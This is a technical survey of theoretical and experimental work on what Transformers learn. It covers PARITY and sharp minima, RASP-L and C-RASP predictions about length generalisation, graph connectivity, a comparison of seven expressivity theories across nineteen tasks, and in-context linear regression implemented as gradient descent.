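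Strong amplification also magnifies errors in the weights. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin move all the weights $\theta$ by a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and average the squared change in the output. For a network with $L$ layers, width $d$ greater than $12L$ and outputs of ±1, they prove that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2 \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

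In a wide network the last term is negligible, so for PARITY the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. At a fixed length, a small enough change to the weights does no harm, but any fixed change, however small, causes errors on long enough strings. The weights that compute PARITY are therefore a sharp minimum, an isolated point at the bottom of a very steep valley in the loss.

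The hand-written networks illustrate the difference. Adding 0.001 to the output of the two-layer PARITY network without layer normalisation makes it classify every 101-bit string as odd. Adding 0.001 to the readout of the MAJORITY head changes none of its classifications at that length, because even a one-vote majority gives a readout of 0.005. At a million bits, the same change would reverse nearly half of the head's classifications on random strings. The theorem gives no useful lower bound for MAJORITY, but this does not prove that its minima are flat.

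Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on strings of practical length, from 4 to 30 bits, and measured sharpness in the runs that succeeded. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower for MAJORITY and FIRST and hardly rose. In training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

The same theory predicts how Transformers generalize from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and networks trained to fit these learned functions had flatter minima than networks trained to fit the true ones. Flatter minima occupy more of the weight space, and gradient-based training tends to find them.

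Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model outputs the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the current bit and the previous result. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that PARITY is well within TC⁰, the circuit class associated with Transformers, so a lack of expressive power does not explain why these steps help.

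Training can still reach a sharp minimum, as some of the runs at 25 bits did. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. It also assumes very long strings and attention without a causal mask. Altabaa and colleagues add that the theory covers only Boolean functions with uniformly random inputs, which excludes tasks such as copying and addition.

### Short programs and longer strings

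The RASP-generalisation conjecture, from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, does cover such tasks. The conjecture is that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to do the task at every length. The task must have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

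RASP-L excludes operations that a network could learn only for the lengths it has seen. Its variables are small integers, and its programs can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions. Counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeats all have short programs. No simple program is known for PARITY, ordinary addition or copying a string with repeats. In the paper's experiments, models generalised to longer inputs on the first four tasks but not on the last three. Models trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. On PARITY, accuracy was no better than chance for strings only five tokens longer than those in training.

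More persuasive evidence comes from changing a task so that its shortest program changes. For PARITY, the experimenters labelled each bit with a letter and trained the model to list the labels of the 1s with a running parity. The output for a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 is + c − d +, where + means even and − means odd. Most runs then generalised to 50 bits once the training strings were longer than about 35. For the most-frequent-symbol task, having the model write out steps that have no short RASP-L program made performance worse. Training data also mattered, since models trained on counting sequences of only one length did not generalise at all.

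The conjecture predicts only which tasks trained models will generalise on, and the paper explicitly does not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no short RASP-L program.

### A learner that sees every short string

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove part of the conjecture using an extended C-RASP in place of RASP-L. C-RASP programs can count, and the extension also lets them use nearby positions, such as $j = i-1$, and repeating patterns, such as whether $i$ is even. Access to nearby positions makes induction heads possible.

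For each context length $n$, their learner considers every Transformer that gives exactly the right outputs on all strings of length up to $n/2$ and picks one, $T_n$, whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest among them. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends only on the tokens' positions.

They prove that this learner succeeds whenever a single limit Transformer computes the task at every length. A limit Transformer is an idealised Transformer with unlimited context, fixed width and precision, and position information that is only local or periodic. The proof works by elimination. The correct solution has finite complexity, so the learner never needs to exceed that complexity by much, which leaves finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate fails on some string, so once the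 training data includes the shortest such string for each, every remaining candidate is correct at all lengths.

Every program in the extended C-RASP translates into a limit Transformer, so the guarantee covers MAJORITY, balanced brackets of one type and copying without repeats. Copying without repeats needs an alphabet at least as large as the string is long, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, for alphabets that grow. Huang and colleagues also prove that PARITY has no program in the extended C-RASP. A program can check whether a string made only of a's has even length, because the last position's index gives the answer, but the index no longer gives the answer once other symbols can come between the a's.

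A limit Transformer provably cannot copy arbitrary strings with repeats. When it processes the second half of a string, it can use only about $C \log N$ bits of information about the first half, where $N$ is the length of each half and $C$ is a constant. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits requires all $N$. This argument does not rule out PARITY, which requires only one bit about the first half. The translation from programs to limit Transformers works in only one direction, so the absence of a program does not by itself prove that the learner fails.

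The predictions nevertheless matched the experiments. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages, the models generalised on the 13 that have programs and failed on the four that do not. One of those four looks trivial, as it consists of the strings whose last symbol other than e is b. The researchers chose training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so strings longer than those in training helped determine the settings.

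Real training is much more limited than the idealised learner. The learner sees the right output for every bit string of up to 50 bits, about two quadrillion in all, and fits them exactly. It searches all settings of the weights, at any width and depth, without getting stuck. It also minimises a complexity measure that ordinary training does not include, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation keeps the position penalty small in wide networks. It considers only networks whose internal use of positions stays the same when the input shifts along the context. The learner has no starting weights or learning rate, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that length generalisation in practice is often sensitive to both.

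### How long the training strings must be

The elimination proof shows that some training length is enough but gives no way to find it. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) ask when two limit Transformers, such as the target and the trained model, must agree on longer strings if they agree on all strings of length up to $N$.

Their answer is that a short string can often stand in for a long one. A uniform head returns the same average for a million bits with 600,000 ones as for 1 0 1 1 0. If two networks depend on their input only through that average, and they agree on the five-bit string, they also agree on the long one. The proof finds a short substitute that works for both networks at once. For one layer with $p$ bits of precision, agreement to within $\varepsilon$ on short strings gives agreement to within a constant times $\varepsilon$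 at every length, if $N$ is on the order of

$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\; \frac{B^2 \Delta^7 |\Sigma|^6 \tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, $B$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the position pattern, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols and $\tau$ is how far back nearby attention reaches. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second term by 64. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term is about four billion, far beyond the lengths in any of these experiments. Izzo and colleagues note that attention may sharpen much earlier than the first term implies, in which case only the second term is needed.

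For two layers, the bound grows exponentially with the size of some first-layer weights. A generalised induction head, which predicts the next token from earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, needs training strings of length $\varepsilon^{-\Theta(k^2)}$ by the paper's heuristic estimate. In the paper's experiments, error levelled off as test strings grew longer. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer strings, and at a higher value for larger alphabets, longer periods and larger $k$. These trends match the theory, but the experiments do not test the exponents.

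No general formula can give an exact training length for every C-RASP program. If one existed, we could find out whether a program accepts any string by comparing it with a program that rejects everything, checking only strings up to the computed length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can decide this. For a restricted class with fixed precision, a bound exists but is exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* proves that two fixed-precision Transformers that agree up to a certain length agree everywhere. Izzo and colleagues' bounds apply only to Transformers with one or two layers, and only to approximate agreement. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework for length generalisation, but lists the missing bound as one of the framework's problems.

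### Graph connectivity and the choice of training data

None of these theorems describes how the weights change during training. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does so for one task, determining which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The input is a table $A$ with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and 1s along the diagonal.

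Ye and colleagues simplify the Transformer by replacing softmax with ReLU and appending each layer's output to the vectors instead of adding it. The first layer starts from the tables $I$ (the identity) and $A$. With its attention matrix set to the identity, it computes scores $I + A^2$, which are positive for nodes up to two steps apart. Multiplying the scores by $A$ gives $A + A^3$, which reaches three steps. Each further layer triples the distance, so $L$ layers handle every graph whose diameter (the longest shortest path between connected nodes) is at most $3^L$. They also prove that, with nonnegative weights and enough nodes, no setting of the weights handles every graph of diameter $3^L + 1$.

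If each layer treats all node labels alike, its weights split into two parts. One part follows edges and computes powers of $A$, as above. The other uses only the nodes' degrees, or numbers of neighbours. In the first layer, this second part can add a score proportional to $d_i d_j$, the product of two nodes' degrees. In many random graphs, the score is a good guess at whether two nodes belong to the same component, because well-connected nodes usually do. It fails on two separate cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other, because all the degrees are high and pairs of nodes in different cliques also get high scores.

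The gradient determines which part grows. If we slightly increase the degree part, the average loss changes in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected } i,j} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected } i,j} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\right]$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the resulting increase in the pair's score and $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability of a connection that the network already predicts. A positive total pushes the degree part down. Early in training, $\phi$ is low for most connected pairs, so both parts grow. Later, the edge-following part identifies pairs within $3^L$ steps. At $\phi = 0.99$, such a pair contributes only about 0.01 in favour of the heuristic, and the false connections in disconnected graphs outweigh it. But the edge-following part can never reach a pair more than $3^L$ steps apart. If $\phi$ is 0.01 there, the pair contributes 99, nearly ten thousand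 times as much. Enough connected graphs beyond the limit will therefore keep the heuristic alive.

Ye and colleagues prove that if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward, gradient descent with weight decay removes the degree part entirely. The proof assumes nonnegative weights of the two-part form, a particular loss, and gradients averaged over all possible graphs instead of a sample. The condition on penalty and reward must also hold for the final trained weights, so the theorem does not give the share of difficult graphs at which the outcome changes.

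Experiments with fewer restrictions support the account. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer Transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs. Accuracy was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but close to zero on two separate ten-node chains. Those chains have diameter 9, the largest that two layers can handle, so limited expressivity did not cause the failure. Adding layers did not help, but the same architecture generalised to the chains when graphs with diameters above 9 were removed from the training data. In the simplified model, a small share of training graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

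A one-layer model can handle graphs with diameters up to 3, but when Ye and colleagues made the training graphs even easier, with diameters only up to 2, the model solved the shorter test chains and failed on the longer ones.

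## Testing theoretical predictions on trained Transformers

Researchers usually test a theory on tasks they chose themselves, and the theory usually does well. Huang and colleagues predicted correctly for all 17 of their regular languages. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that Transformers with soft attention and fixed precision recognise exactly the languages definable in a simple logic that describes what came earlier in a string. The Transformers that Li and Cotterell trained generalised perfectly to longer strings on languages inside this class and consistently failed on languages outside it.

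But MAJORITY is also outside this class, and Altabaa and colleagues trained small Transformers that solve it on strings eight times longer than any in training. They were testing seven theories on the same set of tasks, which they chose partly because the theories make conflicting predictions about them.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Each theory replaces the Transformer with a simpler model and classifies tasks by whether that model can do them at every length.

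| Theory | A task is "easy" if |
|---|---|
| Star-free | hard attention with a causal mask can do it, which excludes both totals and odd-or-even counts |
| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates can do it |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits can do it with MAJORITY gates added |
| C-RASP | a fixed program that counts over prefixes can do it |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines, each holding a small part of the input, can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages |
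| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | wherever we cut the input in two, the second part needs only a fixed-size summary of the first and a fixed number of its tokens |
| Sensitivity | its average sensitivity grows more slowly than its length |

(Schnabel and Tomlinson, two of the three authors, also helped to devise BAPO.)

The labels "easy" and "hard" imply more than the theorems prove. TC⁰ is an upper bound on what softmax Transformers with logarithmic precision can compute, so "easy" means only that the theorem does not rule the task out. For C-RASP, "easy" means that someone can write down weights that solve the task. No theorem connects BAPO to Transformers. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately set these differences aside to test how well each simplified model predicts what trained networks do.

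The final comparison has 19 tasks. Besides MAJORITY and PARITY, they include ALL (whether every bit is 1), ANY (whether at least one bit is 1), binary addition, and recognizing balanced brackets of one or two types (Dyck-1 and Dyck-2) with limited or unlimited nesting depth. In INDEX, the network has to output the symbol at a given position, and in harder versions it has to look up two or three bits and combine them. In the sparse tasks, the relevant positions never change, but the network has to learn which ones they are. In the graph tasks, the network receives a list of edges and has to determine whether one particular edge is on it, or whether a path connects two nodes.

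In $k$-hop induction, the network applies an induction head $k$ times. In the string $c\,d\,b\,c\,a\,b\,d\,a$, the last symbol is $a$. It occurred earlier at position 5, followed by $b$ at position 6, so the one-hop answer is $b$. That $b$ occurred earlier at position 3, followed by $c$, so the two-hop answer is $c$. A third hop gives $d$.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer of width 256 on inputs of one size and tested it on new inputs of the same size. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256, measured in bits for most tasks and in bracket pairs or nodes for others. Training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples, and every run lasted 2,048 steps.

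The second experiment tested length generalisation by training each network on sizes 8 to 32 and evaluating it on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 configurations, combining three network sizes, from two layers to eight, with nine ways of encoding positions. Both experiments used five random seeds.

The third used five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each prompt described the task, gave three solved examples and asked for the answer to a new input of size up to 128. The experimenters switched reasoning off because the theories cover a single pass through the network, without intermediate tokens.

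A network passed at a given size if its normalised accuracy was at least 90%, where 0% is the accuracy of the best constant answer and 100% is perfect accuracy. Addition and brackets used plain accuracy on the whole answer instead. A task counted as easy if the best run, configuration or model passed at the largest size. For length generalisation, a single trained network also had to pass at every smaller size.

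### Scores for the theories and for a constant guess

The table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory. For comparison, the last row gives the score of a rule that classifies every task as hard.

| Theory or rule | One length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
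| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP predicts better than the constant rule in both experiments with small Transformers. TC⁰ and MPC predict worse than the constant rule in every experiment, since they classify every task as easy except the two about paths in graphs. On pretrained models, the constant rule predicts better than all seven theories. C-RASP's lead on longer inputs is consistent with *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), which concludes that neither AC⁰ nor TC⁰ captures length generalisation well and that C-RASP is much more successful.

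Across all seven theories, predictions of "hard" at one length were right 34 times out of 40, and predictions of "easy" were right 47 times out of 83. This is partly because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. Twelve of the 40 "hard" predictions also concern paths in graphs, where every theory that makes a prediction predicts "hard". Without those twelve, "hard" predictions were right 22 times out of 28, still much more often than "easy" predictions.

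Altabaa and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a prediction of "easy" often rests on a construction made by hand, with no guarantee that training will find those weights, and in other cases only on the absence of an impossibility proof. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues take a step towards better predictions. Given a C-RASP program, they bound the number of examples that a larger Transformer needs to learn it, though they have not yet tested the approach in experiments.

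### Correct predictions with the wrong explanation

MAJORITY is the clearest case where theory wrongly predicted that a task would be hard for Transformers. The star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO analyses all make this prediction because they assume that each attention head selects only a few positions, and such a head cannot add up a whole string. The trained networks solved MAJORITY at every size and generalised to 256 bits. The error comes from the assumption about attention heads, so the result counts against hard attention as a model of what Transformers learn.

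A theory can correctly predict a failure without explaining it. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP theories all predict that PARITY is hard because their models cannot express it at every length. The trained networks did fail, but they failed even at eight bits. There are only 256 strings of that length, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. Accuracy on a sample of these training examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five seeds. A limit that applies to arbitrarily long strings cannot explain this, since an averaging head and a nine-entry table in the MLP would be enough for eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory, which concerns how hard the weights are to find, comes closest to the real cause.

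Even that explanation is incomplete, because some of the Transformers that Hahn and Rofin trained learned PARITY on longer strings. The failure at eight bits must therefore depend partly on the training recipe.

C-RASP has a similar problem with retrieval. It is the only one of the theories that predicts $k$-hop induction is hard for every $k$, because counting over prefixes cannot look up a symbol by its content. In the experiments, small Transformers learned one hop at every size, and five of the 27 configurations generalised to longer strings. With two hops they succeeded only on strings of eight symbols, and with three hops they never succeeded. The prediction therefore fails for one hop and holds for two and three, even though the reason for it applies equally to all three. Lack of depth does not explain the failures either. Sanford and colleagues constructed a Transformer for $k$ hops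 with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is three layers for two or three hops, and the trained networks had four.

The INDEX tasks follow the same pattern. C-RASP predicts that all of them are hard when the range of positions grows, yet the networks learned plain INDEX at every size. They had trouble only when they had to combine the bits they looked up. They learned AND and OR of two or three bits up to sizes between 16 and 64, depending on the version, and could not learn parity. Of C-RASP's ten correct "hard" predictions at one length, five depend on its inability to look things up: the two harder versions of INDEX, two-hop and three-hop induction, and edge existence. Since trained networks can look things up, these five are weak evidence that C-RASP describes what limits the networks.

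Edge existence only requires finding one edge in a list, but the networks still could not learn it from the final answer alone. They did learn it when Altabaa and colleagues also labelled every edge with whether it matched the query. The networks then passed at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, and one configuration generalised to graphs with 256 nodes. However, the new version also moved the query from after the list to before it. This lets a network check each edge as it comes, rather than keep information about every edge until the end. The experiment shows that small Transformers can learn the lookup, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra labels.

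### Paths in graphs, and the conjectures behind them

Every theory that covers the path tasks predicts that they are hard. For Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO there are proofs. The other predictions in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues depend on unproved conjectures:

- For directed graphs, TC⁰ and C-RASP rely on L ≠ NL. L is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input, and NL also allows the machine to guess.
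- For undirected graphs, TC⁰ and C-RASP rely on NC¹ ≠ L, where NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth.
- For both kinds of graph, MPC relies on the one-vs-two-cycles conjecture. This holds that machines with limited memory need a growing number of rounds to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones.

None of them depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis (Science Official, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026).

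The two conjectures are not needed to show that C-RASP cannot decide whether one node has a path to another. Suppose a graph has two hubs, A and B, and each of $m$ other nodes has an edge to exactly one of them. There are $2^m$ such graphs, and a node has a path to A exactly when its edge goes to A, so a program that answers correctly for every node must tell all these graphs apart. By the same counting argument as for retrieval, a program with a fixed number of counts cannot do this once $m$ is large enough, whether or not the edges have directions.

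The networks failed on both path tasks even with eight nodes. These failures match the predictions but provide little evidence about TC⁰ or the conjectures, which concern graphs of unbounded size. Ye and colleagues' Transformers learned to find connected nodes in larger random graphs, but they received a table of connections and far more training graphs, while the networks here received a list of edges and at most 65,536 examples. A network that cannot learn to find a single edge in a list is also unlikely to learn to follow a path.

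### How much the grades depend on the design

Some grades would probably change with more training. Altabaa and colleagues note that the AND and OR versions of INDEX look learnable with more data. Accuracy on binary addition was still improving with more examples and varied widely between seeds. If both grades changed to "easy", C-RASP's score at one length would fall from 16 to 14, and AC⁰'s would rise from 12 to 14.

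Scoring the best run errs in the other direction, because a task can count as easy even when most runs fail. The parity of a few hidden bits counts as easy at one length, although only one of 25 runs succeeded at size 256. Dyck-1 with unlimited depth counts as easy for longer inputs because of one seed in one of the 27 configurations. Scoring the best run is reasonable for testing whether training can ever find a solution, but less so for predicting the result of an ordinary run.

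The 90% threshold is also weaker than what the theorems describe. A C-RASP program for MAJORITY has to be right on every string, but at 256 bits the threshold allows errors on about 4.8% of strings. Exact ties make up 5.0% of strings, so a network could get nearly every tie wrong and still pass.

The one-length experiment used a single architecture with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. On Dyck-1 with unlimited depth, its networks failed when trained directly on 128 or 256 bracket pairs, yet another network trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded on 256. The successful network had no position encoding, only a start marker and a causal mask. The difference in position encoding plausibly explains the result, since the C-RASP program for this task only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and never uses their positions.

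No positional encoding worked for every task. Relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens, worked for one-hop induction. Sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed pattern of waves to the input vectors, worked for INDEX when the queried positions stayed within the first 20. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding a task needs. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, the need for very long training strings may be another reason why networks that could express a solution generalise only partly.

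### Small Transformers and pretrained models

The pretrained models succeeded on different tasks from the small Transformers. Without reasoning, they reliably solved only ALL and edge existence, both of which require detecting whether one particular item is present. The small Transformers had failed at edge existence when trained only on final answers, but they learned MAJORITY and INDEX at every size. All five pretrained models failed at those two tasks as inputs grew longer.

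Since these models presumably use the same basic architecture, a theory of the architecture alone cannot explain the reversal. Altabaa and colleagues point to differences in tokenisation, training data and training methods. The tasks also differed. In INDEX, each small network had a separate token for every position and thousands of training examples, while a language model had to find a numbered position in a line of letters after seeing three examples in its prompt. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026.

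With a moderate amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128, but not brackets, binary addition or the version of INDEX that takes the AND of three bits. It may have failed on brackets because the answer had to list every legal next token after every prefix of the string. On addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding them would not have changed the grade.

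## In-context regression: a construction compared with trained weights

Altabaa and colleagues evaluated networks only by their answers. For in-context linear regression, a small problem, researchers have also compared the weights of a hand-written network with those of a trained one. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a linear rule, then a new input whose output the network has to predict. The rule changes between prompts but the weights don't, so the network has to infer the rule from the examples. As Zhao notes, linear regression is useful here because we already know the natural statistical answers.

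### One gradient step as attention

One attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). For a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ examples, the least-squares loss and the gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i - W x_i \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^\top$$

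If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a query $x_q$ after one step is

$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x_q)\, y_i$$

This is an attention head without the softmax, which theorists call linear attention. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, the example outputs are the values, and each score $x_i \cdot x_q$ is used directly as a weight.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3.

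| Example | Key | Value | Score | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The sum is 30. With a learning rate of 0.2, $\eta/N$ is 0.1 and the head predicts 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same result, since it moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8)/2 = 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. With a rate of 0.4, the weight becomes 2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct because both examples satisfy $y = 2x$. A softmax head with these values would return an average between 2 and 4.

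The rate 0.4 gives the exact answer for these inputs, but not in general. If both examples were (1, 2), the same rate would give a weight of 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4. The learning rate is built into the layer's weights, so training has to find a single rate that does well on average.

In the full construction, each example is one token containing $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the query token contains $x_q$ and a 0. With $W$ starting at $W_0$, the matrices are

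$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

The layer subtracts each token's new prediction from that token's second entry. At rate 0.2, the examples become (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the query token becomes (3, −3). The output step reverses the sign of the query's second entry to give a prediction of 3. The examples now hold only the part of each output that the first step did not fit. A second identical layer, again taking keys and values only from the examples, fits half of that remainder and raises the prediction to 4.5, exactly as a second gradient step would. The network carries out these steps by updating the data, so it never stores the regression weight.

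### Comparing the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer, without an MLP, on tasks with ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output. For each task, they drew a weight vector from a normal distribution and inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, without adding noise. Every training step used new tasks. For comparison, they searched for the learning rate that gave the constructed layer the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

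Over five random seeds, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss. On 10,000 new tasks, they also made almost the same predictions and inferred almost the same weight vector from the examples, as measured by how each prediction changed with the query. This agreement is informative because one gradient step is a poor method for this task. Even with the best learning rate, its squared error is about half that of always predicting 0, whereas least squares would make no error because ten noiseless examples determine the ten weights.

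To compare the weights, we first remove differences that do not affect the output. The output depends on only two matrix products. $W_K^\top W_Q$ determines the scores, and $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes. Many sets of four matrices give the same two products, so we compare the products instead of the individual matrices. Because there is no softmax, we can also multiply one product by any nonzero number and divide the other by it without changing the output.

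Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the constructed layer has the factors 1 and 0.2, while a trained layer has 10 and 0.02. Both multiply the sum of 30 by 0.2 and predict 6, but a layer with the averages of their factors, 5.5 and 0.11, predicts 18.15. Before averaging, von Oswald and colleagues therefore divided the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the other product by that mean. In the example, this turns 10 and 0.02 into 1 and 0.2. They did not need to undo a rotation, because the tokens entered the layer without a learned embedding.

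After this correction, the trained products visibly matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. This is much stronger evidence of a match than similar predictions would be, because two networks can compute the same function with weights whose average computes a different one.

The layers also failed in the same way on inputs outside the training range. If we double the inputs in the example to get (2, 4) and (4, 8), a rate of 0.4 gives a weight of 8 instead of 2, because the step overshoots. When von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the inputs, the losses of the trained layer, the constructed layer and the average of the two rose together. All three also agreed when the experimenters rescaled the true weights. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with each update reduced by a quarter, lowered the loss over 50 steps just as repeated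 gradient descent did.

Layers trained on a very small fixed set of tasks did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on more than about 2,000 tasks aligned almost perfectly. With some seeds, the loss barely improved for a long time and then suddenly dropped.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect the match. It proves that weights implementing this step are a global minimum of the training loss for one layer of linear attention. The experiment therefore shows that training reached the best solution available to a very restricted network, but not that a network able to run better algorithms would also learn gradient descent.

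### Predictions and probes

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, studied larger networks with softmax attention. They first proved that one Transformer layer can carry out each of four basic operations: moving data between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map. They then combined these operations into two algorithms. One performs a gradient step on a single example, using a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to the number of inputs, $d$. The other updates a ridge regression solution, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

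$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs. The second construction needs a width proportional to $d^2$ because it stores a matrix.

The experiments compared predictions, and the weight vectors those predictions implied, rather than comparing these constructions with trained weights. With eight inputs per example and no noise, a trained 16-layer network closely matched ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$. With noisy data, it matched ridge regression with the best $\lambda$ for that amount of noise.

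The network also followed least squares when it had too few examples to determine the regression weights. Suppose the only example has inputs (1, 1) and output 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, and the conventional least-squares solution is the shortest vector that fits, (1, 1). But gradient descent started from zero also converges to (1, 1), so we can't tell from the network's agreement with least squares whether it inverts a matrix or takes many gradient steps.

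The best-fitting method depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues found a closer one-layer match to a gradient step, using linear attention and putting each input and its output in the same token.

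Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the activations. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12, the order in which both constructions compute them. However, a nonlinear probe worked better than a linear one, and the constructions store both quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. The probes show that the activations contained this information, but not that the network used it.

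### Deeper networks and softmax

Linear-attention networks with several layers usually did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. In each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step on the outputs and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

The change helps because gradient descent uses one learning rate in every direction, and a rate small enough for the steepest direction of the loss makes slow progress in the shallowest one. If $X^\top X$ has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, the change turns it into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, curvatures of 10 and 2 become 2.5 and 1.62, so a single rate works much better for both. One linear-attention head can make this change and take the gradient step at the same time.

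For a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, GD++ needed only two tuned numbers, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, to match the trained network's predictions. Averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ also still worked. For a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer, GD++ needed a rate and a $\gamma$ per layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions again matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights usually raised the loss. The simple correction may not have been enough, because scale factors can also move between layers in such a network. The evidence for these deeper networks is therefore mainly about behaviour. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives constructions for a related method, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix to correct for curvature.

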